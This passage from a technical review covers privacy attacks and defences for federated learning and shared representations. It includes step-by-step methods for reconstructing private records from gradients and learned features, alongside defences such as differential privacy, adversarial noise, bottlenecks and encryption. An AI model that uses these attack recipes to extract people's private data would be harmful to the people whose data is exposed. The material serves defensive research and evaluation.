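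They also strengthened the attack. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale their inputs using the average and spread of the current batch. The participant shares only a running average, typically made up of nine tenths of the old value and one tenth of the new batch's. The server sent out the old value itself, so it can calculate

batch average = 10 × (new running average) − 9 × (old running average).

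The attacker can then search for images that produce exactly these averages. In a test on a small ResNet, this gave better reconstructions than the earlier method, which used the running average unchanged.

The table shows what the attacker recovered from larger networks. The first four rows are image classifiers trained on ImageNet. The others are object detectors, which find and label the things in a picture.

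| Network | Images in the update | What the attacker recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | 1 | Coarse structure and colours |
| Swin-T | 2 | Almost only noise |
| SwinV2-T, ConvNeXt-T | 1 | Weak traces of colour |
| MaxViT-T, ViT-B/16 | 1 | Almost only noise |
| YOLOv8-nano, RetinaNet, DETR, in training mode | 1 | Noise or weak colour |
| YOLOv8-nano, in inference mode | 1 | Faint but visible structure |

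A batch normalisation layer in inference mode uses fixed averages instead of calculating them from the current input, which makes the attacker's search easier. Practitioners don't normally train YOLOv8 in this mode. Valadi and colleagues conclude that image reconstruction by this kind of attack "appears improbable in modern, performance-optimized configurations, even at batch size one".

To check whether the attacks failed only because of a poor search, the researchers moved step by step from random noise towards the private image, and at each point compared the next step with ten random steps of the same length. If the gradient contained a usable signal, the step towards the private image should usually have reduced the attacker's error most. For the three detectors in training mode, one of the random steps did better 88 to 97 per cent of the time, so an attacker starting from noise would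 have had almost no signal to guide the search.

This test explains only some of the failures. On versions of ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T adapted to small images, the step towards the private image nearly always did best, yet the attack failed. Valadi and colleagues suggest that many different images produce similar gradients in these networks. On full-sized ImageNet pictures, the test could not distinguish vulnerable networks from resistant ones.

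The attack on YOLOv8-nano also shows how easily a failed attack can be mistaken for evidence of privacy. The attacker's error differed by only about one part in ten billion between noise and the private image. The search produced a uniform blank image with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and worked only when the researchers used 64-bit numbers.

*Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) supports the main conclusion. It found that searches of this kind need the fewest special assumptions but perform poorly, and do worse on well-trained models. Federated averaging with several local steps resisted them without added defences. When participants fine-tuned only a small part of a large model, attackers did fairly well on small images but failed on large ones.

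Guo and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the attacker's reconstruction error that grows with the square root of the batch size and of the image resolution. This gives only limited support to federated learning, because a larger batch raises the maximum error without guaranteeing a worse reconstruction. The proof also assumes that the function the attacker minimizes has a single lowest point, which is rarely true for neural networks.

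For images, a model update seems to reveal less than a representation. ViT-B/16 has essentially the same design as the 12-layer CLIP encoder discussed earlier. An attacker who received one image's gradient from ViT-B/16 recovered only noise, while a decoder recovered much of the scene from CLIP's last layer. The comparison somewhat favors the decoder, because it had learned from many photographs what images look like and the gradient attacker had not.

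Valadi and colleagues deliberately left out attackers with that kind of knowledge. They point to GradViT, a 2022 attack that used a separate trained network as a guide to reconstruct images of 224 by 224 pixels from the gradients of vision transformers, the family that includes ViT-B/16. The GradViT paper also reported that vision transformers were more vulnerable than older designs.

The evidence has other gaps. Valadi and colleagues tried only one private image in each setting and judged success partly by eye. Their study covers only images and only servers that follow the protocol. The researchers warn that common medical systems, with small networks and low-resolution images, resemble the designs they found vulnerable. Five of the seven researchers work at Scaleout Systems, which develops federated learning software, and that is a reason to want independent tests.

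### A server that changes the model

*No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies a malicious server and tabular data, such as census records. The server can send participants any parameters but cannot add layers or otherwise change the network's design. All it knows about the data is the range of each column.

The attack uses the first layer of the network. Each neuron there multiplies the values in a record by its weights, adds them up, adds a bias, and outputs zero if the result is negative. A record for which the output is zero contributes nothing to that neuron's gradient. The server exploits this as follows:

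1. It gives every neuron in the layer the same weights but a different bias. Every record then has one score, its weighted sum, and each neuron responds only to records whose scores are above its own threshold.
2. The participant computes the gradients for all its records together and returns them.
3. The server rescales the gradients of two neurons with neighbouring thresholds and subtracts one from the other. Records above both thresholds cancel out, which leaves those with scores in between.
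4. If only one record is left, the server divides the gradient for the weights by the gradient for the bias and obtains the record exactly, as it did with the navigator's trip.
5. In the next round, the server places new thresholds inside the intervals that still contain several records.

The server must tell a single record from a mixture of records. This is hard with tables, because a mixture looks as plausible as a true record. Diana and colleagues solve this by randomly changing the last layer's weights in every round, which changes how much each record counts in a mixture. The server then checks whether it can build the previous round's result for an interval from the new results for its smaller parts. If one of those parts still contains two records, their proportions will almost certainly have changed and the check will fail.

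In the main test, a participant trained a three-layer network on 2,048 income records. The server recovered all of them within 11 rounds, confirmed them all by round 12, and produced no false records. An earlier attack needed 20 rounds even with its most favourable setting. After four rounds, that earlier attack had recovered nearly 1,000 true records but also produced about 430 false ones, and the attacker could not tell them apart.

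Mixing 2,048 records in one update therefore gave no protection against this server. Secure aggregation might not stop the attack either, because the total of several participants' gradients is still a sum over records, so the server might just have more records to separate. Diana and colleagues leave tests against such defences to future work.

Participants can defend themselves by inspecting the model before they use it, though Diana and colleagues assume that they don't. A first layer of 1,000 neurons with identical weights would be easy to notice. Guo and colleagues recommend this kind of check, and they regard attacks that alter the model as effective but impractical because participants can detect them so easily. Detection is only that easy if somebody has built the check into the software.

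### The Swedish hospital pilot

In 2022, two Swedish healthcare providers, Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital, tried out federated learning to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection (IMY) provided guidance, and AI Sweden, the national centre for applied AI, provided support. IMY's *Federerad maskininlärning mellan två vårdgivare* (2023) describes the project and the authority's assessment.

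The providers agreed on a model and on which patient details to use, such as sex, age and length of stay. Each was to train the model on its own patients' data and send the resulting weights to a central server, which would combine them and return the result for further training. They used no real patient data during the project.

IMY considered whether this arrangement would disclose one provider's patient data to the other. It examined two attacks that require only the combined model and the attacker's own patient records.

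In membership inference, the attacker runs records of its own patients and some invented ones through the model, and trains a second model to tell the two apart from the outputs. It then applies this second model to other possible patients. Everyone in the training data had heart failure, so if the attacker finds that a 67-year-old woman with blood group AB was included, it also learns her diagnosis.

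In the other attack, which IMY calls model inversion, the attacker invents a patient and changes the details until the model predicts readmission with near certainty. According to IMY, such a patient was probably in the training data. This inference is less convincing, because the model may only have learned that patients of that kind are often readmitted.

The providers estimated that either attack would take a specialist a couple of weeks and might not succeed. In its English summary, IMY calls it "possible, albeit cumbersome" to obtain the other provider's personal data. The authority concluded that the providers would be disclosing personal data to each other and would need a legal basis to do so. Patient data is generally secret under Swedish law, even between public bodies. IMY added that its conclusion did not apply to every form of federated learning.

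Valadi and colleagues cite this case as an example of how fear of gradient inversion can stop a useful project, which they say was not extended as a result. But the attacks in IMY's report do not use gradients. The attacker is the other hospital, not the server, and it works from the combined model, so IMY's objection would remain even if gradient inversion never worked.

Secure aggregation would not have resolved the objection either, because both hospitals would still have received the combined model. With only two hospitals, each could also have calculated the other's weights, as the scout did with the navigator's reply, if it knew how the server combined the two sets of weights.

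The report suggested reducing the risk through measures including simpler models, less training on the same records, and differential privacy. A follow-up study, *Can the use of privacy enhancing technologies enable federated learning*, tested differential privacy and fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on data it cannot read. The study found the encryption promising. This encryption hides the updates from the server, but it doesn't protect against a hospital that can read the finished model.

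IMY has since become more encouraging. Its *Integritet och ny teknik 2020–2024* (2025) urges Sweden to invest in privacy-enhancing technology, which it takes to include federated analysis, and calls for clearer guidance because uncertainty about the rules discourages innovation. This is mostly a change of emphasis, since the 2023 report had already left room for other forms of federated learning.

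*A sandbox study proposal for private and distributed health data analysis* (2025), from a Swedish project on research into conditions such as Parkinson's disease and stroke, shows why guidance was needed on how the law applies to secure aggregation. It notes that the partial results participants send may count as personal data even though they are encrypted.

In June 2026 a government inquiry, Utredningen om integritetsfrämjande teknik i förvaltningen, went further and recommended in its report, *En stärkt förmåga till modern datadelning* (2026), that public bodies use more privacy-enhancing technology. The report classes federated learning as a way to minimise the data that people share, and puts secure multi-party computation, which includes secure aggregation, in a separate category for protected processing. It prioritises a common government service for secure multi-party computation,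 and says that public bodies still need a legal basis for processing personal data when they use these technologies.

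## Ways to make shared representations more private

A designer can protect shared representations by adding noise that gives a mathematical privacy guarantee, training the system against a simulated attacker, sending less, or encrypting the messages. These methods protect different information from different people, so a system may need more than one.

### Noise with a guarantee

Differential privacy limits how much a message can reveal about any one item of an agent's data. Let D and D′ be two versions of the data that differ only in that item, and let M be a randomised procedure that turns data into messages. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible messages,

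Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The privacy budget is ε, and a smaller budget means stronger privacy. At ε = 1, changing the item can make a message at most about 2.7 times as likely. The number δ, usually tiny, allows for rare exceptions to this limit. If δ is zero and a recipient thinks the two versions equally likely beforehand, its probability of picking the right one is at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 73 per cent at ε = 1 and 52.5 per cent at ε = 0.1.

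Nothing a recipient does with the message can weaken the guarantee, so it holds against teammates that have the encoder and against attacks nobody has invented yet. It also holds against colluding agents if the budget covers all the messages they pool. It protects most directly against membership inference, but it also limits reconstruction and attribute inference to the extent that they depend on the protected item.

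Zhao, Ze and colleagues (2023), in *DPMAC*, made the first attempt, as far as they knew, to give such a guarantee for messages in multi-agent reinforcement learning. They introduce the idea with a game in which each agent holds a private bit and wants to know the sum of everyone's bits. Before sending its bit, an agent replaces it with a fair coin toss with probability

p = 2/(e^ε + 1).

At ε = 1, p is about 0.54. The coin matches the true bit half the time, so the agent sends the true bit with probability 0.73.

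Suppose an agent has nine teammates, six of whom hold a 1. On average it receives 5.2 ones instead of 6, because the coin tosses pull the total towards the middle. Since it knows p, it can correct for this:

estimated sum = (ones received − 9p/2) / (1 − p).

This corrected estimate averages exactly 6. Zhao and colleagues score the game by comparing the true sum with the agent's average guess, so the estimate counts as perfect. But it is poor in a single round, because its standard deviation is about 2.9. If the bits were fair coin tosses, an agent that ignored all the messages and always guessed 4.5 would typically be wrong by only 1.5.

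The noise matters less in large groups. With 900 teammates, the standard deviation is about 29, so the agent can estimate the proportion of ones to within about 3 percentage points. This kind of noise therefore suits statistics about large groups much better than individual messages, such as a scout telling a navigator which corridor is blocked.

Privacy also gives the agents conflicting interests, since each would like the others to be more open than it is. Zhao and colleagues prove that such games have an equilibrium under certain conditions. In the two-player version of the bit game, an agent's best choice of p is a constant minus the other agent's p, so if one agent adds more noise, the other does best by adding that much less. When both agents have the same constant, any two values of p that add up to it are an equilibrium, including some that leave one agent far more exposed than the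 other.

### How DPMAC protects learned messages

In the full system, each agent adds its own noise, because there is generally no trusted party to collect the true messages and combine them. At each step, an agent does the following:

1. Its sender network uses an observation and action to compute the mean and spread of a distribution, and draws a message from it.
2. The sender limits the length of the message vector to C, so that changing one item of data can move it by at most 2C.
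3. It adds Gaussian noise, with a variance that depends on C, ε, δ and the number of recipients.
4. Each recipient combines the messages it receives and uses the result to choose its next action.

The sender and receiver networks train with the privacy noise included. The sender can learn to reduce its own randomness to compensate for the added noise, and the receiver can learn how much to rely on a noisy message.

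Zhao and colleagues tested DPMAC in simulation on two navigation tasks and one in which predators chase prey. When they added privacy noise to two earlier communication methods, the agents did worse than agents that did not communicate. DPMAC's performance dropped only slightly at ε = 1 and ε = 0.1, and in most cases it matched or beat the agents without communication. At ε = 0.01 it still did well on the navigation tasks but clearly worse on the chase.

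These results are surprisingly good. At ε = 0.01, a recipient could tell two versions of a protected observation apart only about 50.3 per cent of the time. A single message with that guarantee would hardly help a navigator choose a corridor. The tasks may need little communication, or the messages may reveal more about the current observation than the privacy budget implies.

The proof gives some reason to suspect the latter. It assumes that each message draws on a random sample of the agent's experiences, which reduces the noise needed because any one experience may be left out. The pseudocode, however, computes each message from the current observation and action. An agent that always used its current observation would get no benefit from the sampling and might need considerably more noise to provide the same privacy guarantee.

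### What the budget covers

DPMAC protects individual transitions. A transition is what an agent observed, did and received as a reward at a single time step. If the scout's camera takes ten images a second, a person who stands in front of it for ten seconds appears in 100 transitions. Hiding whether that person was there at all means hiding a change to all 100, which can make the effective privacy budget up to 100 times as large.

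The loss also grows with the number of messages, because a recipient can average out the noise when a fact stays the same. Zhao and colleagues' formula for an episode of T steps simplifies to

total budget = ε · [1 + β(T − 1)],

where β is a setting between 0 and 1. With ε = 1, β = ½ and 100 steps, the total is 50.5, which guarantees practically nothing. To keep the original budget for the whole episode, the agent must multiply the variance of the noise by T. For 100 steps, that makes the standard deviation ten times as large.

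Some other guarantees cover more than a single transition. *Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* protects whole trajectories in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. *Communication-Efficient Differentially Private Gradient Tracking for Distributed Optimization via Local Updates* (2026) protects all the messages that agents send while solving an optimisation problem together, however long they continue. The total privacy loss from an endless series of messages can stay finite only if later messages add less and less to it, as in ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on. This is possible when a calculation settles on an answer, but the scout's hundredth message may need to be as informative as its first.

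Total privacy loss can grow without limit as an agent makes more updates. In *Privacy Preserving Gossip Learning* (2026), an agent that makes K updates has a privacy budget of (Kε, Kδ).

*To What Extent Can Inherent Communication Noise Guarantee Privacy* (2026) proves that, under suitable conditions, the noise already present in radio links can keep moving agents' total privacy loss bounded indefinitely, so they may not need to add more. But the proof covers only how an agent weighs accurate tracking against control effort, and does not show that radio noise would hide a face in a camera image.

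These newer guarantees cover optimisation, control and game-playing. They do not solve DPMAC's problem of protecting messages whose content the agents learn for themselves.

### Training against a simulated attacker

Most learned defences train a stand-in attacker, usually a decoder, and then alter the messages so that this attacker fails while the agents can still do their task. The hiding network for cars and the cache filter of Asif and colleagues both work this way. These methods are designed to stop attackers that resemble the stand-in from reconstructing the raw observations or inferring facts the designer has named.

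Chen, Qiang and Ruan (2022), in *Adversarial Representation Sharing*, apply the idea to each representation separately:

1. One participant trains an autoencoder and gives the encoder to everyone.
2. Each participant encodes its own data and trains a stand-in decoder on the results.
3. For each representation z, the participant calculates which small change would most increase the decoder's error. It makes this change in n steps and shares the result.

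Each step is

z ← z + (b/n) · sign(m · ∇D),

where D is the distance between the original image and the decoder's reconstruction, ∇D is the gradient of that distance with respect to z, and b limits how far any number in z can move. Chen and colleagues write ε for this limit and call it a privacy budget, but it has nothing to do with differential privacy. It restricts the size of the change and guarantees nothing about what a recipient can learn.

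The m in the formula is a secret mask, a random list of zeros and ones that each participant generates for itself. The participant changes only the numbers in its representation that the mask marks with a one. Without the mask, an attacker could alter its own representations in the same way and train a new decoder on them.

A randomly guessed mask matches the victim's in half the positions on average. On handwritten digits, an attacker with a mask that matched in half the positions had a reconstruction error of 0.082, compared with 0.021 for an attacker with the correct mask. Chen and colleagues calculate that for representations of 256 numbers, the chance of a random mask matching at least three quarters of the victim's is less than one in a thousand trillion.

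An attacker that knows one of the images the victim has shared, such as a public photograph, may not need to guess the mask. It can run that image through the common encoder and compare the result with what the victim sent. The numbers that differ are the ones the mask allows to change, so one known image could reveal nearly the whole mask. The attacker could then train a decoder for everything else the victim shares.

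At the strength Chen and colleagues recommend, the noise also reduced accuracy from 97.2 to 92.8 per cent on the digits and from 93.7 to 88.3 per cent in classifying faces as male or female.

A participant can also declare certain attributes private. The noise then pushes a stand-in classifier towards the same fixed answer for everyone, because if it only made the classifier wrong, an attacker could reverse the answers. When participants declared sex and smiling private, the attacker's accuracy on both fell to about 50 per cent. When they did not, a classifier could still identify sex from the protected representations 90 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues present this as an advantage, since the same representations can serve many tasks, but it also leaves exposed any attribute that a participant forgets to declare.

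### Breaking learned defences

Retraining the attacker on protected messages is an obvious test, but it can still underestimate the leak. Yang, Li and colleagues, in *Measuring Data Reconstruction Defenses in Collaborative Inference Systems*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2022, showed this for three defences: training the encoder against a decoder, adding random noise, and randomly setting most of the numbers to zero. In each case the system also trained with the defence in place. Their attacker can query the protected encoder and has similar images. It proceeds as follows:

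1. It trains its own copy of the system without any defence.
2. It runs the same images through both encoders, which gives pairs of protected and unprotected features.
3. It trains a "distiller" network to turn protected features into something close to unprotected ones.
4. It trains a decoder on the cleaned features, together with the distiller.

The distiller helps the attacker because unprotected features guide its training, so it learns to extract information that an ordinary decoder misses. By the data processing inequality, it cannot add any information about the victim's image.

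The table gives mean squared errors for photographs of faces when the system shares an early layer. The ordinary attack also trains its decoder on protected features.

| Defence | Ordinary attack | New attack | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.010 | – | – |
| Training against a decoder | 0.124 | 0.032 | 74.2% |
| Random noise | 0.172 | 0.090 | 47.7% |
| Setting numbers to zero | 0.088 | 0.052 | 40.9% |

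The 74.2 per cent reduction is the largest in the study and is not typical. The same defence held up much better at a much deeper layer, at least against this attack. There, the new attack reduced the error by only 1.6 per cent, from 0.187 to 0.184, compared with an error of 0.067 without any defence. However, attackers don't need to know the system's design. In a test on CIFAR-10, copies with two other architectures worked about as well as one with the right architecture.

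Later evidence from language models also counts against relying on noise or rounding without a guarantee. Politis and Pappas (2026), in *Separating Measurement Failures from Defence Failures in Split Language-Model Privacy*, re-examined earlier experiments on models that a user's device and a server train together. For one set of seven protected versions, the designers had set 0.02 as the most an attacker should gain over guessing. In all seven, an attacker predicting which of five classes the next byte of text belonged to exceeded the accuracy of guessing by 0.097 to 0.112. The attacker could also estimate how much punctuation a passage contained, with a correlation 0.79 to 0.89 above the baseline.

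Although punctuation itself is hardly sensitive, the result shows that much information about the text survived the defences. Learned defences can make an attacker's work harder, and may be worthwhile when they have few drawbacks. Without further evidence, they can be relied on only against attacks that someone has tried.

### Sending less

An agent can also protect an observation by leaving most of it out of the message. An information bottleneck does this during training by penalising the information a message M carries about the observation O:

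minimise L_task + β · I(O; M).

L_task is the agents' error on their task, and a larger β makes the messages less informative. Zhao and colleagues cite several systems that use such methods to save bandwidth by making agents' messages compact. Limiting the information in a message also limits what it can leak. By the data processing inequality, a message that carries at most two bits about an observation carries at most two bits about any private fact in it, whatever attack a recipient uses.

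The limit applies only to the average amount of information a message reveals. Suppose an encoder randomly sends a person's name 1 time in 100 and sends nothing otherwise. If there are 1,024 equally likely names, the messages carry an average of 0.1 bits about the name, yet they fully reveal the names of one person in 100.

Restricting an agent to a fixed set of possible messages puts a firmer limit on what a recipient can learn. If the agent can send only K different messages, receiving one can multiply the recipient's overall chance of guessing a fact correctly by at most K, however the messages are encoded. A one-bit message could raise the chance of guessing one of 1,000 equally likely names from 0.1 to at most 0.2 per cent. But for a fact with two equally likely values, such as whether anyone is home, one bit could raise the chance from 50 to 100 per cent.

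A designer who uses an information penalty must also be able to measure the information. Huang and Poupart used one in their experiment on census records to hide each participant's protected function, and estimated the information with a neural network t that scores pairs of representations and secrets. The estimate is

E[t(z, y)] − log E[exp t(z, y′)],

where y is the secret that belongs with z and y′ is one drawn at random. This can never exceed the true mutual information on average over the data, but it can fall far below it. If the network gives every pair a score of zero, the estimate is zero.

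Politis and Pappas give the example of a message that copies an observation with 256 equally likely values. The message leaks all 8 bits, but the estimate of the leakage can still be zero. A low estimate may therefore mean only that the estimating network is poor, so a designer needs an upper bound on the leakage to guarantee privacy.

The more protective of Huang and Poupart's two methods also needed a trusted central server with access to everyone's data. Participants who trusted a server that much might not need to share representations with one another. In the other method, each participant worked alone and could not take its partner's data into account.

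Agents can sometimes share something other than observations. In *Privacy-Preserving Decentralized Actor-Critic for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, they share rankings of trajectories and keep their observations, actions and rewards private. Five trajectories can be ranked in only 120 ways, so one ranking of them contains less than 7 bits of information. It may still reveal a lot about an agent's goals, which could be sensitive if the agent acts for a person or company.

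An agent can send only the fact the recipient needs for its decision. The scout, for example, can report that the left corridor is blocked without describing the person standing there. This does not protect privacy when the needed fact is itself private.

Suppose a robot asks the lift in a block of flats to keep its doors open longer because a resident walks slowly. The request takes only one bit, but it reveals that the resident walks slowly. A better encoder cannot remove that information without also removing the request. The building's owner could instead change the task by keeping the doors open longer for everyone, or control who receives the request and how long they keep it.

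An agent can also reveal a secret by how it words a message. *Selection-Invariant Communication Compilers for Privacy-Aware Multi-Agent LLM Workflows* (2026) calls this selection-channel leakage. Suppose an assistant normally writes "busy until three" but writes "unavailable" whenever its user has a hospital appointment. Neither message mentions a hospital, but anyone who notices the pattern can tell those days from the others. Choosing the least revealing wording for each message separately can create this kind of pattern. The paper's remedy is to make the form of a message depend only on public inputs and on what the recipient is allowed to know.

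### Encrypting the fusion

Encryption can hide the content of messages from the server that combines them. In *Sarus*, several companies detect objects in the same road scene with their own systems, and a server combines the detections without decrypting them. The encryption scheme lets the server add encrypted numbers, so *Sarus* has to reduce the whole task to addition.

Suppose one company places a car at position 100 with a confidence of 0.8, and another places it at 107 with a confidence of 0.6. Each sends two encrypted numbers, its confidence and its confidence multiplied by the position:

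(0.8, 80) + (0.6, 64.2) = (1.4, 144.2).

The server computes this sum without seeing any of the numbers. A recipient with the key decrypts the sum and divides 144.2 by 1.4, which gives a combined position of 103. The real system uses seven numbers for each object type and grid cell, so recipients can also work out an object's size and its position along the other axis.

Encryption hardly affected the combined detections. In 8,008 comparisons, the boxes that the encrypted system drew around objects overlapped almost perfectly with those from an unencrypted version. But for a scene with 25 detections, a company had to send more than 26 MB, compared with less than 10 KB without encryption. Preparing a message also took 300 to more than 1,000 times as long, reaching about 0.36 seconds for 25 detections.

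*Sarus* concludes that real-time use is feasible when the system compresses detections and leaves out empty cells. That seems optimistic for busy roads, because a car travelling at 50 km/h covers five metres in 0.36 seconds, and the server and recipient still need time to process the data.

The server also receives more information than its designers' stated goal allows. Each encrypted entry has an unencrypted label giving the object type and grid cell, and the confidence totals are also unencrypted. This reveals to the server that a particular company detected a pedestrian in a particular part of the scene, and with roughly what confidence.

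Hiding this would mean encrypting the totals and sending an entry for every cell, including empty ones. One example in the paper, with three types of object, has 1,442 cells. At the measured 4.5 milliseconds per cell, preparing them all would take about 6.5 seconds, unless the system packed many cells into one encrypted message.

Even perfect encryption would not hide the combined scene from its recipients, who must decrypt it to use it and can then see where every detected pedestrian is. If only two companies take part, each can also subtract its own contribution from the result to find the other's, as with secure aggregation.

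Privacy also depends on who holds the decryption key. *Sarus* does not specify who creates the keys or who may decrypt, and it assumes the parties do not collude. If the server worked with someone who had the decryption key, they could read each company's messages separately. The paper suggests future versions could require several parties to cooperate before anyone can decrypt.

Politis and Pappas found the same problem in a simpler scheme that scrambles hidden representations with a secret rotation. The rotation offers some protection against someone who records the network traffic, but the server holds the same secret to undo it, so anyone who breaks into the server can read the original representations.

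*Sarus* also encrypts finished detections, which are easier to combine than hidden representations. Networks that fuse representations usually multiply them and apply nonlinear functions, which is harder to do on encrypted data. *Partitioning for Intrinsic Model Inversion Resistance in Collaborative Inference* (2025) reports that researchers have usually tested encryption for split networks on models of limited size, and that delay and complexity remain major obstacles.

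### What a sound test needs

A privacy test should first specify the adversary and everything it receives. Politis and Pappas describe a scheme in which a device hides a user's real data among decoys before sending it to a server for training. An attack that used only the representations did no better than the design allowed. But the server also received gradients from the device, and these were exactly zero for every decoy, so it could separate the real data from the decoys perfectly in all 4,096 batches inspected in each run. Limiting the gradients and adding noise stopped that particular leak and slightly reduced accuracy.

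The tester must also show that the attack can succeed. One evaluation that Politis and Pappas examined used labels shifted by one position, so it measured how well an attacker could predict the next token rather than recover the current one. Its results therefore did not show whether the defence hid the user's text.

A tester can catch such mistakes by also running the attack on unprotected messages, where it should work, and on randomly shuffled secrets, where it should do no better than chance. In another set of experiments, only 4 of the 24 planned attacks passed such checks. Those four were still enough to show leaks in 13 of the 19 protected versions, because a working attack that succeeds proves a leak even if all the others are broken.

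The tester should train the attacker after the designer has finished the defence. The attacker should have full knowledge of how the defence works, and should have its weights if a teammate would have them. Yang, Li and colleagues' results suggest trying several attacks, including one that first cleans the protected features. Besides trying to reconstruct the raw observations, the tester should try to infer particular facts, such as a person's identity, health or presence. Some of these should be facts that the designer did not train the defence to hide, since Chen and colleagues' defence left such facts exposed.

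Averages can hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose an attacker guesses a yes-or-no fact correctly 50.5 per cent of the time. The attacker may have learned almost nothing about anyone, or may know the answer for one person in 100 and be guessing for the rest. Testers should report results for the most exposed people as well as the average, and include enough people to find them. If an attack fails on all 30 people in a test, its true success rate could still be nearly 10 per cent.

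Finally, the attacker should receive whole histories of messages, because a teammate or server can store them. For the scout, this means hours of messages in order, with their timing and any gaps. The tester should also keep some people and buildings out of the attacker's training data. Otherwise, nearly identical images from the same few seconds could appear in both training and testing, and the attack would appear to work better on people and buildings it has not seen than it really does.
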